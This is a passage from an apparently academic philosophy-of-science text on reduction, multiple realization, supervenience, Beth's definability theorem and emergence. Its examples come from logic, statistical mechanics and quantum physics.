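Anti-reductionists can reply to Sober that our deduction explains why pendulum clocks slow down and why balance-wheel clocks do, but not why they agree. The deduction would be just as valid if the agreement were a coincidence. This is a better reply than the claim that disjunctions can't explain. Butterfield cites Robert Batterman's similar distinction between explaining one instance of a pattern and explaining why we should expect the pattern at all. Fodor felt the difficulty too, and Loewer (2009) recounts that he admitted in 1997 that he didn't know the answer to the question in Loewer's title, *Why is there anything except physics?*

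Sober discusses the claim that only higher-level sciences "capture" such patterns. If someone asks what pineapples and prime numbers have in common, it is a joke to answer that each is a pineapple or a prime number. Sober replies, correctly, that describing a pattern is different from explaining it, but the question about the clocks is a request for an explanation.

Sometimes T_b can provide one. Most solids expand and become less stiff as they warm, and physicists trace both effects to the fact that atoms resist being squeezed together more strongly than being pulled apart. So it isn't a coincidence that both kinds of clock slow down.

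In other cases the realizers share a property that makes the disjunction unnecessary. Millikan mentions the cooks' rule that baking soda bubbles when mixed with something sour. Vinegar, lemon juice and buttermilk contain different acids, but one deduction covers them all because they all supply hydrogen ions, which react with baking soda to release carbon dioxide. A property with many unlike realizers can therefore still have a short definition, so the second premise of the anti-reductionist argument doesn't follow from the first.

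Temperature is another example. Let Ω(E) measure how many states a system can be in when its energy is E. For gases, solids and radiation alike, physicists can define T by

1/T = k_B d(ln Ω)/dE

If two large bodies can exchange energy, the number of states available to the pair is greatest when 1/T is the same for both. If we assume all these states are equally probable, the bodies will almost certainly end up at nearly the same temperature. This deduction doesn't depend on what the bodies are made of, so it explains why such different things obey the same law.

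Even this unity has limits. *T Falls Apart* (2023) examines four ways of giving temperature a meaning, using heat engines, thermometers, kinetic theory and the radiation from hot bodies. It argues that when physicists extend these methods to bodies moving at very high speeds, they get conflicting temperatures and have no reason to prefer one over the others.

Nobody has found a physical property shared by all money or by all pain. But a common history can also explain why unlike things behave alike, and David Papineau has argued that selection can provide such an explanation. Animals that avoid injury tend to leave more offspring, whatever mechanism is responsible, so natural selection can produce the same behaviour in species with very different brains. This weakens Kim's comparison with jade, because it gives us some reason to expect that species we haven't studied will also avoid injury,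 including Martians if they evolved.

Sober's reply therefore succeeds against the claim that T_b can't explain a law if the definitions are disjunctive. But a case-by-case deduction may still not explain why the cases agree. To explain that, scientists may need a shared property, a history of selection or, for materials near a critical point, a mathematical limit.

### How common multiple realization is

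Other critics question the first premise. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that neuroscientists rely on similarities between the brains of different species, for instance when they study monkeys to learn about human vision. They suspected that multiple realization seems common because philosophers describe mental states coarsely and brain states finely. We can say that a hungry person and a hungry octopus are in the same mental state only if we ignore many differences in how they behave. If we ignored as many differences between their brains, we might say that their brain states are the same too.

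In 2000, Lawrence Shapiro used corkscrews to pose a dilemma about multiple realization. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design pull corks in the same way, so they don't count as different realizers in any interesting sense. Corkscrews with different mechanisms do, but they may have little in common except that they remove corks, which is true by definition. If so, there are few laws to reduce when multiple realization is genuine.

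The clocks are a modest counterexample. Their mechanisms differ, and it isn't true by definition that they lose time when they get warmer. But they share this law largely because both are made of metal. A wooden pendulum hardly expands, so a clock with one loses very little time when it gets warmer.

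## Supervenience and Beth's theorem

If a property has infinitely many realizers, we can't define it by listing them, because a definition has to be finitely long. But the lower-level facts might still determine which things have the property. Philosophers call this supervenience. Higher-level properties supervene on lower-level ones if two things can't differ in their higher-level properties without differing in their lower-level ones.

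The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a forger who copies El Greco's *View of Toledo* so exactly that every molecule of pigment is in the right place. The copy must have the same colours and shapes as the original, so these supervene on the pigments. Perhaps it must also be just as beautiful, though that is more controversial. But it will sell for much less, because El Greco didn't paint it.

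Donald Davidson made supervenience central to the philosophy of mind in 1970. He held that mental properties supervene on physical ones, although he thought no strict laws connect the two. Many philosophers hoped supervenience would let them believe that everything depends on physics without believing that everything reduces to it.

### Objects and worlds

Butterfield suggests that "can't" in the definition should cover possible paintings as well as actual ones. Probably no two actual paintings match in every molecule, so the claim that matching paintings are equally beautiful would be trivially true if it covered only actual ones.

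"Can't" may also be stronger or weaker. By the Wiedemann–Franz law, two metals at the same temperature can't differ in how well they conduct electricity without differing in how well they conduct heat, but they might if the laws of nature were different. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even most dualists accept that the mental supervenes on the physical given the actual laws, but they deny that it would under all possible laws.

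The price of a painting may supervene on the physical facts about the whole world, including who painted it and how the bidders behaved, even though it doesn't supervene on the painting's pigments. Kim called the version for individual objects local supervenience and the version for possible worlds global supervenience. Global supervenience means that if two worlds match in the lower-level properties and relations of all their objects, they also match in the higher-level ones.

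Kim and Terence Horgan objected that this is too permissive, because it allows a world in which moving one hydrogen atom in deep space changes what people on Earth are thinking. Robert Stalnaker replied that we shouldn't define materialism so as to rule out silly versions of it, and Butterfield agrees.

Supervenience also doesn't guarantee that the lower-level properties explain the higher-level ones. For example, the surface area and volume of a perfect sphere supervene on each other. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Supervenience* reports that philosophers now more often appeal to grounding, a relation meant to capture what holds in virtue of what.

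### Endless definitions

Local supervenience gives us a way to define beauty in terms of pigments. For every possible beautiful painting, we write a complete description of its pigments, and then we join these descriptions with "or". Every beautiful painting satisfies the resulting definition, because its description is included. Conversely, any painting that satisfies the definition has exactly the same pigments as some beautiful painting, so by supervenience it is beautiful too.

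If paintings can be beautiful in infinitely many ways, this definition is infinitely long. Butterfield and Isham therefore describe supervenience as definitional extension that allows infinitely long definitions. This is why supervenience looked weaker than reduction, and why some philosophers identified emergence with supervenience without reduction.

When there are only finitely many lower-level predicates, and the descriptions may use nothing else, the list is finite. Ten predicates, for example, give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, complete descriptions of an object. But *Note on Supervenience and Definability* (Humberstone 1998) shows that even then we may not get a single definition. Suppose a theory implies that if two paintings in the same world are both varnished or both unvarnished, then they are both beautiful or both not beautiful. In each model, the beautiful paintings must then be the varnished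 ones, the unvarnished ones, all of them or none of them. The theory implies that one of these four definitions is correct in each model, but which one may vary between models. To get one definition for all models, we also have to compare the models with one another.

### Beth's theorem

Logicians make this comparison precise. Let T be a first-order theory whose vocabulary consists of some lower-level predicates and a higher-level predicate P. T implicitly defines P if, whenever two models of T have the same domain and the lower-level predicates apply to the same things in both, P also applies to the same things in both.

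If T implies an explicit definition of P, it also defines P implicitly. In 1953 the Dutch logician Evert Beth proved the less obvious converse, that whenever a first-order theory implicitly defines P, it implies an explicit definition of P, with a finite formula in the lower vocabulary. So if we understand supervenience as implicit definability in a first-order theory, it isn't weaker than explicit definability.

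van Benthem (2026), in *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy*, notes that the result follows from a theorem by William Craig. According to Craig's interpolation theorem, if one first-order sentence implies another, there is a sentence between them, which the first implies and which implies the second, and which contains only vocabulary that the two have in common. The proof also uses the compactness theorem, by which anything that follows from infinitely many first-order sentences follows from finitely many of them. It goes like this:

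1. Make a copy of T, with a new predicate P′ in place of P. A model of T and its copy together amounts to two models of T with the same domain and the same lower vocabulary. Since T implicitly defines P, the two theories together imply that P and P′ apply to the same things.
2. By compactness, this already follows from finitely many sentences. Join enough sentences of T into one long sentence, A(P), so that A(P) and A(P′) imply that P and P′ apply to the same things.
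3. Let c be a new name. Then "A(P) and P(c)" implies "if A(P′), then P′(c)".
4. These two sentences share only c, the lower vocabulary and the words of logic. So by Craig's theorem there is a formula φ(c) in that vocabulary such that "A(P) and P(c)" implies φ(c), and φ(c) implies "if A(P′), then P′(c)".
5. Nothing in this last implication depends on which predicate P′ is, so we can change it back to P. Since T implies A(P), it follows that T implies "P(c) if and only if φ(c)". T contains no assumptions about c, so the same holds for everything, and φ defines P.

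Suppose, for example, that T has three axioms: whatever is G is P, whatever is P is H, and whatever is H is G. Together they determine what P applies to, although none of them is an explicit definition of P. "A(P) and P(c)" implies H(c), and H(c) implies "if A(P′), then P′(c)", because under A(P′) whatever is H is G and whatever is G is P′. So we can take H(c) as φ(c), and the definition is "x is P if and only if x is H".

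### The order of a field

Beth's theorem grew out of his thinking about Padoa's method, which the Italian logician Alessandro Padoa described in 1900 for showing that a term has no definition in a theory. We look for two models of the theory that agree on everything except that term. If we find them, the term can't be defined, because the defining formula would have to pick out different things in the two models even though the terms in it are interpreted the same way in both.

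One example is the theory of ordered fields. A field is a collection of numbers, such as the rational numbers (fractions), that we can add, subtract, multiply and divide, except by zero. An ordered field also has a relation ≤ that puts all the numbers in a line and fits the arithmetic, meaning that adding the same number to both sides preserves the order, and the product of two numbers that are at least zero is at least zero. Can we define ≤ using only addition and multiplication?

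The field Q(√2) contains all numbers of the form a + b√2, where a and b are rational. Changing every a + b√2 to a − b√2 preserves sums and products. For example, (1 + √2)² = 3 + 2√2, and (1 − √2)² = 3 − 2√2. We can't distinguish √2 from −√2 using only addition and multiplication, since each is just a square root of 2.

We can therefore order this field in two ways. In the usual order, √2 is positive. In the second order, x comes before y whenever the changed version of x is smaller than the changed version of y in the usual order. The second order makes √2 and 1 + √2 negative, but it still satisfies all the axioms. The two models have the same numbers, sums and products but different orders, so ≤ is not definable from addition and multiplication in the theory of ordered fields.

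For a theory to define the order, the order must be fixed in every model, not just in some. The rational numbers have only one possible order, and we can define it because a rational number is at least zero exactly when it is the sum of four squares. But this definition fails in Q(√2), so the general theory can't imply it.

The result changes if we add axioms. In a real closed field, such as the field of all real numbers, every positive number has a square root, and every polynomial of odd degree has a zero. Now addition and multiplication fix the order:

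x ≤ y if and only if there is a z such that y − x = z²

In any ordered field, every square is at least zero. In a real closed field, the converse also holds, so the formula is correct. The converse fails in Q(√2) with its usual order, where √2 is positive but isn't the square of any number in the field.

This example also shows that Beth's theorem guarantees the existence of bridge laws, but not that T_b together with them implies the laws of T_t. Nagel required both. The theory of real closed fields implies a definition of ≤, so we have connectability. But suppose that T_b contains only the axioms for fields. The complex numbers satisfy these axioms, and every complex number is a square, so the definition would make every number both ≤ and ≥ every other. T_b with this definition therefore doesn't imply the laws of order, and derivability fails. Derivability holds if we add to T_b everything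 that the theory of real closed fields implies about addition and multiplication alone.

### Matching worlds

Beth's theorem depends on how we state implicit definability. Butterfield states it in terms of isomorphism. Two models are isomorphic if we can pair off their objects one to one so that every predicate applies to objects in one model exactly when it applies to their partners in the other. On his version, if two models of T are isomorphic when restricted to their lower vocabulary, they must be isomorphic as wholes. He takes this to be equivalent to the usual version for the models of any theory.

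Butterfield's condition is weaker than implicit definability. Let T be the theory that there are exactly two things and exactly one of them is P, with no lower-level predicates except identity. Any two models of T are isomorphic, since we can pair the thing that is P in one with the thing that is P in the other, so Butterfield's condition holds. But if the two things are Ann and Bob, P may apply to Ann in one model and to Bob in another, so P has no definition, by Padoa's method.

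van Benthem gives an isomorphism version that works. Every pairing that preserves the lower vocabulary must also preserve P. In the example, pairing Ann with Bob and Bob with Ann preserves identity but not P, so this condition fails, as it should.

Philosophers found the same distinctions when they tried to say what it means for two worlds to match. Stalnaker, Brian McLaughlin and Theodore Sider distinguished a weak form of global supervenience from a strong one, and Oron Shagrir and Karen Bennett added an intermediate form. Suppose that some pairing of the objects in two worlds preserves their lower-level properties. The three forms then require the following:

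| Form | What must also be true |
|---|---|
| Weak | Some pairing preserves the higher-level properties, though it may be a different pairing |
| Intermediate | Some pairing preserves both the higher-level and the lower-level properties |
| Strong | Every pairing that preserves the lower-level properties preserves the higher-level ones |

Suppose each world contains only a large painting and a small one. If only the large painting is beautiful in some worlds and only the small one in the others, beauty supervenes on size in the weak global sense but not in the intermediate one. Suppose instead that each world contains two paintings with exactly the same pigments, and exactly one is beautiful. Beauty then supervenes on pigments in the intermediate sense, although the pigments don't determine which painting is beautiful. Butterfield's condition is the intermediate form, and van Benthem's is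 the strong one.

Some philosophers think a clay statue and the lump of clay it consists of are two different things, because only the lump would survive being squashed. The two have the same physical properties, so strong global supervenience fails if we can exchange them in a pairing. In 1999 Sider appealed to the weak form to deal with such cases, but he later withdrew the proposal. Shagrir and Bennett point out that only the strong form guarantees that the lower-level facts determine the higher-level ones. In *Concepts of Supervenience Revisited*, Shagrir (2013) concludes that the strong form is the most advantageous notion of supervenience. It is also the form to which Beth's theorem applies.

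### Leaving out nonstandard models

Geoffrey Hellman and Frank Thompson drew philosophers' attention to Beth's theorem in 1975 and proposed a way to keep supervenience distinct from reduction. The theorem requires P to be fixed in every model of a theory, but some of these may not represent anything scientifically possible.

The best-known examples of nonstandard models come from arithmetic. To any first-order theory that is true of the whole numbers, we can add a name c and the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. The whole numbers satisfy any finite set of these axioms if c names a large enough number. By compactness, the theory and all the new axioms together have a model, in which c is greater than every ordinary number. No first-order theory of arithmetic can exclude such models. Hellman and Thompson suggest that we exclude them ourselves and ask only whether the lower-level facts fix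 the higher-level ones in the remaining models.

One of their cases uses Alfred Tarski's work on truth. They number every sentence of arithmetic and introduce a predicate Tr for the numbers of true sentences. For each sentence S with number n, they add the axiom "Tr(n) if and only if S", and an axiom that Tr applies only to numbers of sentences. In the standard model, the facts about addition and multiplication determine which sentences are true, and therefore what Tr applies to.

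Yet Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines Tr. Suppose φ did. We could then use a technique of Kurt Gödel's to construct a sentence that is true if and only if φ does not apply to its number. φ would apply to the sentence's number if the sentence were false and not if it were true, so φ could not define Tr after all. Truth in arithmetic therefore supervenes on addition and multiplication without being explicitly definable from them. We can still define it with an infinitely long formula, "x is n₁ or x is n₂ or …", which lists the numbers of all the true sentences.

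This doesn't contradict Beth's theorem. The theorem implies that some models of the theory have the same numbers, sums and products but differ in which numbers Tr is true of. These models are nonstandard. They contain extra numbers that satisfy the arithmetical definition of a sentence's number but correspond to no actual sentence, so the axioms "Tr(n) if and only if S" don't apply to them.

Hellman and Thompson also sketch an example from statistical mechanics. If two isolated systems of particles are in exactly the same microscopic state, they follow the same trajectory in phase space and enter regions of higher entropy at the same times. So the microscopic facts determine the entropy. But if T_b lacks measure theory, it can't define the volume of a region, and so it can't define entropy.

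Butterfield broadly accepts the example but complains that it doesn't specify which microscopic properties the two systems must share. Philosophers often speak of "atom-for-atom" duplicates without listing which properties they share. If we can add properties to that list whenever we find a higher-level difference, supervenience becomes trivially true.

The example is also less of an obstacle to reduction than the one about truth. We can remove it by adding measure theory to T_b, as physicists do anyway, whereas no addition to arithmetic gives us a language that can define its own truth predicate. Both examples show that properties can supervene on others without being definable from them once we leave out nonstandard models, but neither shows that mental or chemical properties are related to physical ones in this way.

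### More powerful logics

Another way out is to state scientific theories in a language that isn't first-order. In second-order logic, "all" and "some" can range over properties as well as objects. Butterfield and Isham report that Beth's theorem fails in general for such higher-order languages.

In many cases, however, second-order logic makes explicit definitions easier to find. If T has finitely many axioms, we can join them into one sentence, A(P), and define P as follows:

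P(x) if and only if there is a property X such that A(X) and x has X

If T implicitly defines P, any property that satisfies the axioms must apply to the same things as P, so the definition is correct. Lewis used a similar method to define mental terms. Van Benthem thinks a definition we can produce so routinely seems harmless to opponents of reductionism.

The method doesn't work if T has infinitely many axioms, because we can't join them into a single finite sentence. Second-order arithmetic has no nonstandard models, so adding an axiom of the form "Tr(n) if and only if S" for each of its sentences fixes Tr completely. But Tarski's argument still applies, so no formula of second-order arithmetic defines Tr. Hellman and Thompson later discussed using higher-order languages to distinguish physicalism from reductionism, but were sceptical, as is Butterfield.

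We could also allow definitions to be infinitely long. Frank Jackson and Stalnaker argued that global supervenience then guarantees a definition, just as local supervenience does. Leuenberger (2018), in *Global Supervenience Without Reducibility*, finds a gap in their argument. Even in the infinitary language Leuenberger considers, the alternatives we join with "or" must form a set. If there is no limit to how many objects a possible world can contain, there may be too many alternatives to form a set.

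Leuenberger's counterexample, adapted from the logician Jerome Malitz, involves two kinds of particle. In each of the relevant worlds, the particles of each kind come into existence in a definite order, and every collection of them has an earliest member. If the two orders have the same pattern, a relation S pairs the earliest particle of one kind with the earliest of the other, the next with the next, and so on. If the patterns differ, S relates nothing. The two orders determine S because they can match in at most one way. But Leuenberger proves that any proposed definition of S, however long, is wrong about which particles S relates in some sufficiently large worlds.

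The same thing happens on a smaller scale with finite definitions. A first-order sentence can express that there are 17 knives and 17 forks on a table, or that there are either 17 of each or 18 of each, but no finite sentence covers every case in which the numbers are equal.

Leuenberger grants that if the higher-level properties occur only in worlds below some fixed size, global supervenience guarantees an infinitely long definition. So the counterexample matters most to philosophers who think the mental or the moral depends on the physical in worlds of every size, and it matters less for a theory whose laws limit how many things there can be.

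### Long definitions

We can also accept that supervenience implies definability but deny that every definition gives us a reduction worth having. Beth's theorem sets no limit on the length of the explicit definition, so, as Butterfield remarks, nobody can be sure that beauty has no definition in terms of pigments. Van Benthem suggests that a definition threatens the independence of a higher-level property only if someone can understand and use it.

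A more basic difficulty is that Beth's theorem starts from a first-order theory that fixes P in every one of its models, and nobody has such a theory of beauty. People who believe that beauty supervenes on pigments usually do so because they can't imagine two identical canvases differing in beauty, but that doesn't establish which axioms would fix beauty, or whether any first-order theory could. The theorem therefore shows only that anyone who denies that beauty has a finite definition in terms of pigments must also hold that no true first-order theory implicitly defines it in those terms.

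Physics has better-developed theories. Van Benthem describes how the logician Richard Montague applied the same ideas to determinism. In a deterministic theory, any two possible histories that agree at one time also agree at every later time, so the earlier state implicitly defines the later one. If the theory meets the conditions of Beth's theorem, it also implies an explicit definition of the later state. But we can't always calculate a quantity's value from the formula that defines it.

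### The spectral gap

*Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (2015), by Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf, gives an example from quantum physics. The spectral gap of a quantum system is the difference between its lowest possible energy and the next lowest. It strongly affects how a material behaves at low temperatures.

They considered a square grid of quantum particles, each with the same finite number of basic states. Each particle interacts only with its nearest neighbours, by the same rule across the whole grid. If the gap stays above some fixed amount as the grid grows, physicists call the material gapped. In a gapless material, the possible energies instead become continuous just above the lowest one.

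For each whole number n, Cubitt and his colleagues constructed an interaction rule whose lowest-energy states encode the steps of a computer program running on the input n. Whether the material is gapped depends on whether the program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine this correctly for every program and input, and for some programs, no method can do so even for all the inputs to that one program. So no computer program can correctly determine for every such rule whether the material is gapped.

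Being gapped still supervenes on the interaction rule, because two materials with the same rule can't differ in whether they are gapped. It can also be explicitly defined using only quantum mechanics and ordinary mathematics. A material is gapped if there is a number δ > 0 such that, on every sufficiently large grid, the two lowest energies differ by at least δ.

We can't always deduce whether a particular material is gapped. Suppose that a computer could list the axioms of T_b, and that T_b implies nothing false about these materials. If T_b also implied, for every n, either that the nth material is gapped or that it is gapless, we could program a computer to go through the proofs from T_b until it found the answer for any given n. No program can do this for every n, so for some n T_b implies neither answer.

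Whether this counts against reduction depends on what we include in T_t. If T_t contains only general laws about gapped materials, they may all follow from T_b and the definition. If T_t contains every truth about which of these materials are gapped, it doesn't follow from any T_b of the kind just described. But no computer could list the axioms of such a T_t, so no scientist could write the theory down.

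The result doesn't show that the gap depends on anything besides the interactions between neighbouring particles, or that physics needs new laws for large systems. It also doesn't show that there is a single material for which no program gives the right answer. For each n, either the program that always prints "gapped" or the one that always prints "gapless" is correct, though we may not know which.

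For any finite grid, a computer can calculate the energies as accurately as we like, given enough time. But there is no general method for working out how large a grid we have to examine before we can trust the pattern to continue. The particles in the construction are also highly artificial, each with an enormous number of basic states. Physicists have proved that some much simpler models have a gap. In 1987, for example, Ian Affleck, Tom Kennedy, Elliott Lieb and Hal Tasaki proved this for a chain of magnetic atoms with three basic states each.

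## Emergence and its compatibility with reduction

In Cubitt's grid, the material as a whole is gapped or gapless, but no single particle is. Scientists and philosophers often call such properties emergent, but they use the word in several senses, only some of which rule out reduction.

### Broad's water and ammonia

Broad gave the classic account of emergence in 1925. Suppose someone knows everything about oxygen and hydrogen separately, and about every compound that contains one but not the other. Broad thought this person would still have no reason to expect the two gases to combine, let alone to form something with the properties of water. In Broad's sense, a property of a whole is emergent if nobody could deduce it even from complete knowledge of this kind, so an emergent property cannot be reduced to a theory of the parts.

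Nagel accepts part of this, since "water is translucent" can't follow from premises that lack those terms. But the same limit applies to a clock, which emergentists often gave as an example of something with no emergent properties. We can deduce from mechanics how the hands move, but not how the clock's temperature varies or what magnetic forces its moving parts produce. These features are emergent relative to mechanics, though perhaps not relative to mechanics combined with theories of heat and magnetism.

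For Nagel, a property is emergent only relative to a theory, and theories change. John Dalton's early nineteenth-century atomic theory couldn't explain why atoms combine in the numbers they do, but later atomic theories could. Nagel also rejects the view that "emergent" is just a name for our ignorance. A better theory of hydrogen lets chemists deduce more, but it's still a fact of logic that the old premises didn't imply the new conclusions. In this sense, the Boyle-Charles law is emergent relative to the kinetic theory alone, and reducible once we add the postulate about temperature.

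Broad's other example is harder to answer. He imagined a "mathematical archangel" who could deduce the structure of ammonia molecules and the changes they cause in the nose and nerves, but not what ammonia smells like. Nagel again replies that the theory has no words for smells. But the example is about whether anyone could deduce the bridge law, and Nagel's point about vocabulary doesn't settle that. Lewis's method lets us deduce the postulate about temperature once we know what role temperature plays. The archangel could do the same for the smell of ammonia only if some role captured how it smells, and Broad's followers would deny that.

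Nagel distinguishes emergence as non-deducibility from the doctrine of emergent evolution, according to which new kinds of things and properties appear over time. We can't deduce from geometry that bodies have weight, but nobody thinks that bodies acquired weight after they acquired shape. Conversely, a theory of atoms might imply that ammonia dissolves in water, although this didn't happen on the earth until the planet was cool enough for liquid water.

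### Weak and strong emergence

The philosopher Mark Bedau proposed a sense of emergence that requires a deduction. Crowther (2014) explains in *Appearing Out of Nowhere* that Bedau calls behaviour weakly emergent if it can be derived from the small-scale details and outside conditions, but only by simulating the system step by step.

The Game of Life is a standard illustration of weak emergence. On a grid of squares, a live cell survives to the next step if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. One pattern of five live cells takes 1,103 steps to settle down, and ends as 116 live cells in small groups that stay still, blink or glide away. The rules and the starting pattern imply this result, but nobody knows how to find it without going through the steps. Weak emergence is therefore compatible with reduction, but it doesn't guarantee reduction,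 because a reduction of T_t has to yield general laws and a simulation shows only what happens from one starting state.

*Artificial versus Natural Atoms* (2026) defines weak emergence as behaviour that is predictable in principle but difficult to predict in practice, and strong emergence as behaviour that is unpredictable in principle. Crowther doubts that this distinction is easy to draw. If describing the quantum state of one particle takes N numbers, describing the state of k particles takes N^k. On a coarse grid of 1,000 points, the ten electrons of a water molecule would need 10³⁰ numbers. This is finite, so the calculation is logically possible, but no computer could store that many numbers. Crowther questions whether "derivable in principle" still means much in such cases.

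*The Architecture of Inter-Level Representation* (2026) objects instead that calling something weakly emergent doesn't tell scientists whether a particular kind of derivation could ever succeed. It proposes a test based on symmetry. The laws of mechanics allow every motion to run backwards, so nothing that follows from them alone can distinguish the past from the future. The paper concludes that a century of attempts to derive the arrow of time could never have succeeded, whereas temperature passes the test. But the test rules out only derivations whose premises are all symmetric in time. Physicists can add the assumption that entropy was very low in the distant past, and Nagel's account allows this assumption if there is evidence for it.

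On David Chalmers's definition, strong emergence requires that low-level truths do not "conceptually or metaphysically" necessitate the high-level ones (quoted in *Quantum Processes under Epistemic Constraints*, 2026). His main example is consciousness. He holds that the laws of nature connect brains with experiences, but that there could have been creatures physically identical to us without experiences.

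According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, emergence is compatible with reduction only if it is weak, since strong emergence denies that fundamental physical things determine everything else. This is right if bridge laws have to state identities, but if correlations are enough, even someone who agrees with Chalmers can accept a Nagelian reduction of psychology to neuroscience.

Another sense of emergence is causal. Philosophers such as Robin Hendry and Robert Bishop hold that a whole can influence how its parts behave. If the parts then move differently from how T_b implies they must, T_b is false of them, and no true account of the whole will follow from it. But if they move exactly as T_b implies, the deduction can still succeed, and the disagreement is about what counts as a cause.

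### Novel and robust behaviour

Butterfield rejects this kind of downward causation, but his definition of emergence doesn't mention causes. He proposes that behaviour is emergent if it is novel and robust relative to a comparison class, usually the system's parts. "Novel" means something like "not definable from the comparison class", or perhaps "showing features absent from it". "Robust" means that the behaviour stays the same under various choices of the class or assumptions about it.

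For example, two rods joined by a hinge can open and close, but connecting their free ends with a third rod fixes the angle between them. With rods of 3, 4 and 5 feet, the angle between the two shorter ones is 90 degrees. This rigidity is novel compared with a hinged pair of rods, and it is robust because it doesn't depend on the rods' exact lengths or on their material, provided they are stiff. It also follows from elementary geometry.

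Butterfield admits that deducing novel behaviour sounds impossible, because the conclusion of a valid argument adds nothing to the premises. In *Less is Different*, Butterfield (2011) answers with examples in which the novel behaviour appears after one takes a limit, such as letting the number of particles go to infinity. The example of the rods suggests that a limit isn't always needed. Its premises describe all three rods and how they are joined, so the conclusion can go beyond the facts about pairs of rods without adding anything to the premises.

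Butterfield's main claim is that emergence is logically independent of both reduction and supervenience. Whether or not T_t is emergent, it may or may not reduce to T_b, and it may or may not supervene on T_b. Since reduction implies supervenience, this leaves six combinations:

| Emergent? | Reduces? | Supervenes? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Phase transitions, such as boiling, deduced in the limit of infinitely many particles |
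| Yes | No | Yes | Entropy, if T_b lacks measure theory and entropy counts as novel |
| Yes | No | No | Entangled states, if T_b gives each particle only a state of its own |
| No | Yes | Yes | The mass of a gas, which is the sum of the masses of its molecules |
| No | No | Yes | Truth in arithmetic, if we leave out nonstandard models |
| No | No | No | Theories about unrelated subjects, such as tides and grammar |

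In the 1970s and 1980s, many philosophers thought that emergence was simply supervenience without reduction. If Butterfield is right about truth in arithmetic, such supervenience isn't enough for emergence. The examples of phase transitions and entangled states show that it isn't necessary either. The entropy example adapts Hellman and Thompson's sketch. Butterfield doesn't need it, and he warns that not every concept in such an example would be novel.

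Butterfield acknowledges that logical independence is a modest claim. It means only that the definitions allow every combination, but the laws of nature might still prevent some from occurring.

### Entangled particles

If we measure the spin of an electron along any direction, we get one of two results, "up" or "down". Here are two possible states of a pair of electrons, where ↑↓ means that the first is up and the second down along the vertical direction:

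S = (↑↓ − ↓↑)/√2

T = (↑↓ + ↓↑)/√2

Neither state consists of one state for each electron. If the first electron had its own state, a↑ + b↓, and the second had c↑ + d↓, the state of the pair would be

ac ↑↑ + ad ↑↓ + bc ↓↑ + bd ↓↓

To get S or T, we need ac = 0 while ad and bc are not 0. But if ac = 0, then either a or c is 0, so ad or bc is 0 too. Physicists call states like S and T entangled.

Measurements on one electron alone can't distinguish S from T, because in both states each electron is found up half the time along every direction. But if we measure both electrons along the same horizontal direction, the results always differ in state S and always agree in state T. So two pairs can match in everything true of each electron by itself and still differ as pairs, which means that the properties of the pair don't supervene on those of its members.

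Butterfield agrees with the philosophers who count this as emergence without supervenience. In his terms, T_b is a theory that allows only unentangled states, and perhaps statistical mixtures of them. A mixture can imitate some of the correlations. For example, if half the pairs are ↑↓ and half are ↓↑, the vertical results always differ. But John Bell showed in the 1960s that there is a limit to such imitation. Count "up" as 1 and "down" as −1. Let a and a′ be the first electron's average results along two directions, and b and b′ the second's along two others. If each electron has its own state, we find the average product of their results by multiplying the averages. Then

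ab + ab′ + a′b − a′b′ = a(b + b′) + a′(b − b′)

This can't exceed 2, because all four averages lie between −1 and 1, and mixing such states doesn't raise the maximum. For entangled pairs, suitable directions give 2√2 (about 2.83), and experiments confirm that entangled particles exceed 2.

Supervenience therefore does fail, but for a T_b that no physicist would choose. Ordinary quantum mechanics includes S and T among the possible states of a pair, and physicists deduce the correlations from it. *Quantum mechanics, strong emergence and ontological non-reducibility* (2015) illustrates this with the simplest molecule, made of two protons and one electron. The paper calls the molecule emergent because the three particles are entangled and lose their individuality. But it also explains why the molecule forms. Quantum mechanics implies that the electron has less energy when it orbits both protons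 than when it orbits one.

Crowther points out that this example uses a notion of supervenience different from hers, in which the state of a whole depends on the states of its parts. She compares whole systems as T_b describes them, and entangled states satisfy her notion if T_b is quantum mechanics.

### Forces that depend on configuration

Butterfield's other example of emergence without supervenience is imaginary. Suppose that atoms exerted an extra force on one another whenever three of them formed a triangle, and that some chemical reaction depended on it. This would be a configurational force of the kind that Broad expected in chemistry and Leggett in superfluid helium. Butterfield argues that the reaction wouldn't supervene on the facts described by a T_b that includes only forces between pairs of atoms.

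Whether he is right depends on which possible worlds we compare. Broad thought that atoms in the right arrangement always form a compound with the same properties. If the extra force is a law of nature and we compare only worlds with the same laws, atoms that start in the same arrangement will react in the same way. Supervenience fails only if we also compare worlds in which the extra force is different or absent.

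Physicists who discovered such a force would also try to build a theory of it. If they succeeded, they might well say that chemistry reduced to physics after all. Butterfield thinks this would show how elastic the word "physics" is. The chemical reaction would reduce to the new physics but not to the old physics.

### The shapes of molecules

Some philosophers of chemistry think that such forces may be real. Hendry argues that quantum mechanics by itself doesn't explain the structure of molecules. Ethanol and dimethyl ether, for example, both consist of two carbon atoms, six hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom. Ethanol boils at 78 °C and dimethyl ether at −24 °C, because their atoms are connected differently. But the basic equation for their nine nuclei and 26 electrons depends only on the particles' masses and charges, so it is the same for both substances. The equation is also the same in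 all spatial directions, although molecules have definite shapes.

Chemists usually calculate a molecule's properties using the Born–Oppenheimer approximation. Since even the lightest nucleus is about 1,800 times as heavy as an electron, they treat the nuclei as fixed in certain positions and calculate how the electrons behave around them. Hendry objects that this assumes the molecule's structure instead of deriving it.

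One reply is that the same equation can have many solutions. A ball can rest in either of two valleys although the same law of gravity applies in both. Similarly, ethanol and dimethyl ether are different states of the same particles. Chemists can find their structures by looking for arrangements of the nuclei in which any small change would raise the energy. A molecule's state can also involve a definite shape without favouring any direction, since the distances between the nuclei may be nearly fixed even if the molecule's orientation isn't.

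*Artificial versus Natural Atoms* discusses a similar case, in which electrons settle into a regular pattern. Eugene Wigner predicted the pattern largely by intuition, without solving the quantum equation for many particles, so it looked like strong emergence. The review uses solutions of that equation to account for the pattern, and argues that Laughlin and Pines, two well-known defenders of emergence, underestimated what the equation can explain.

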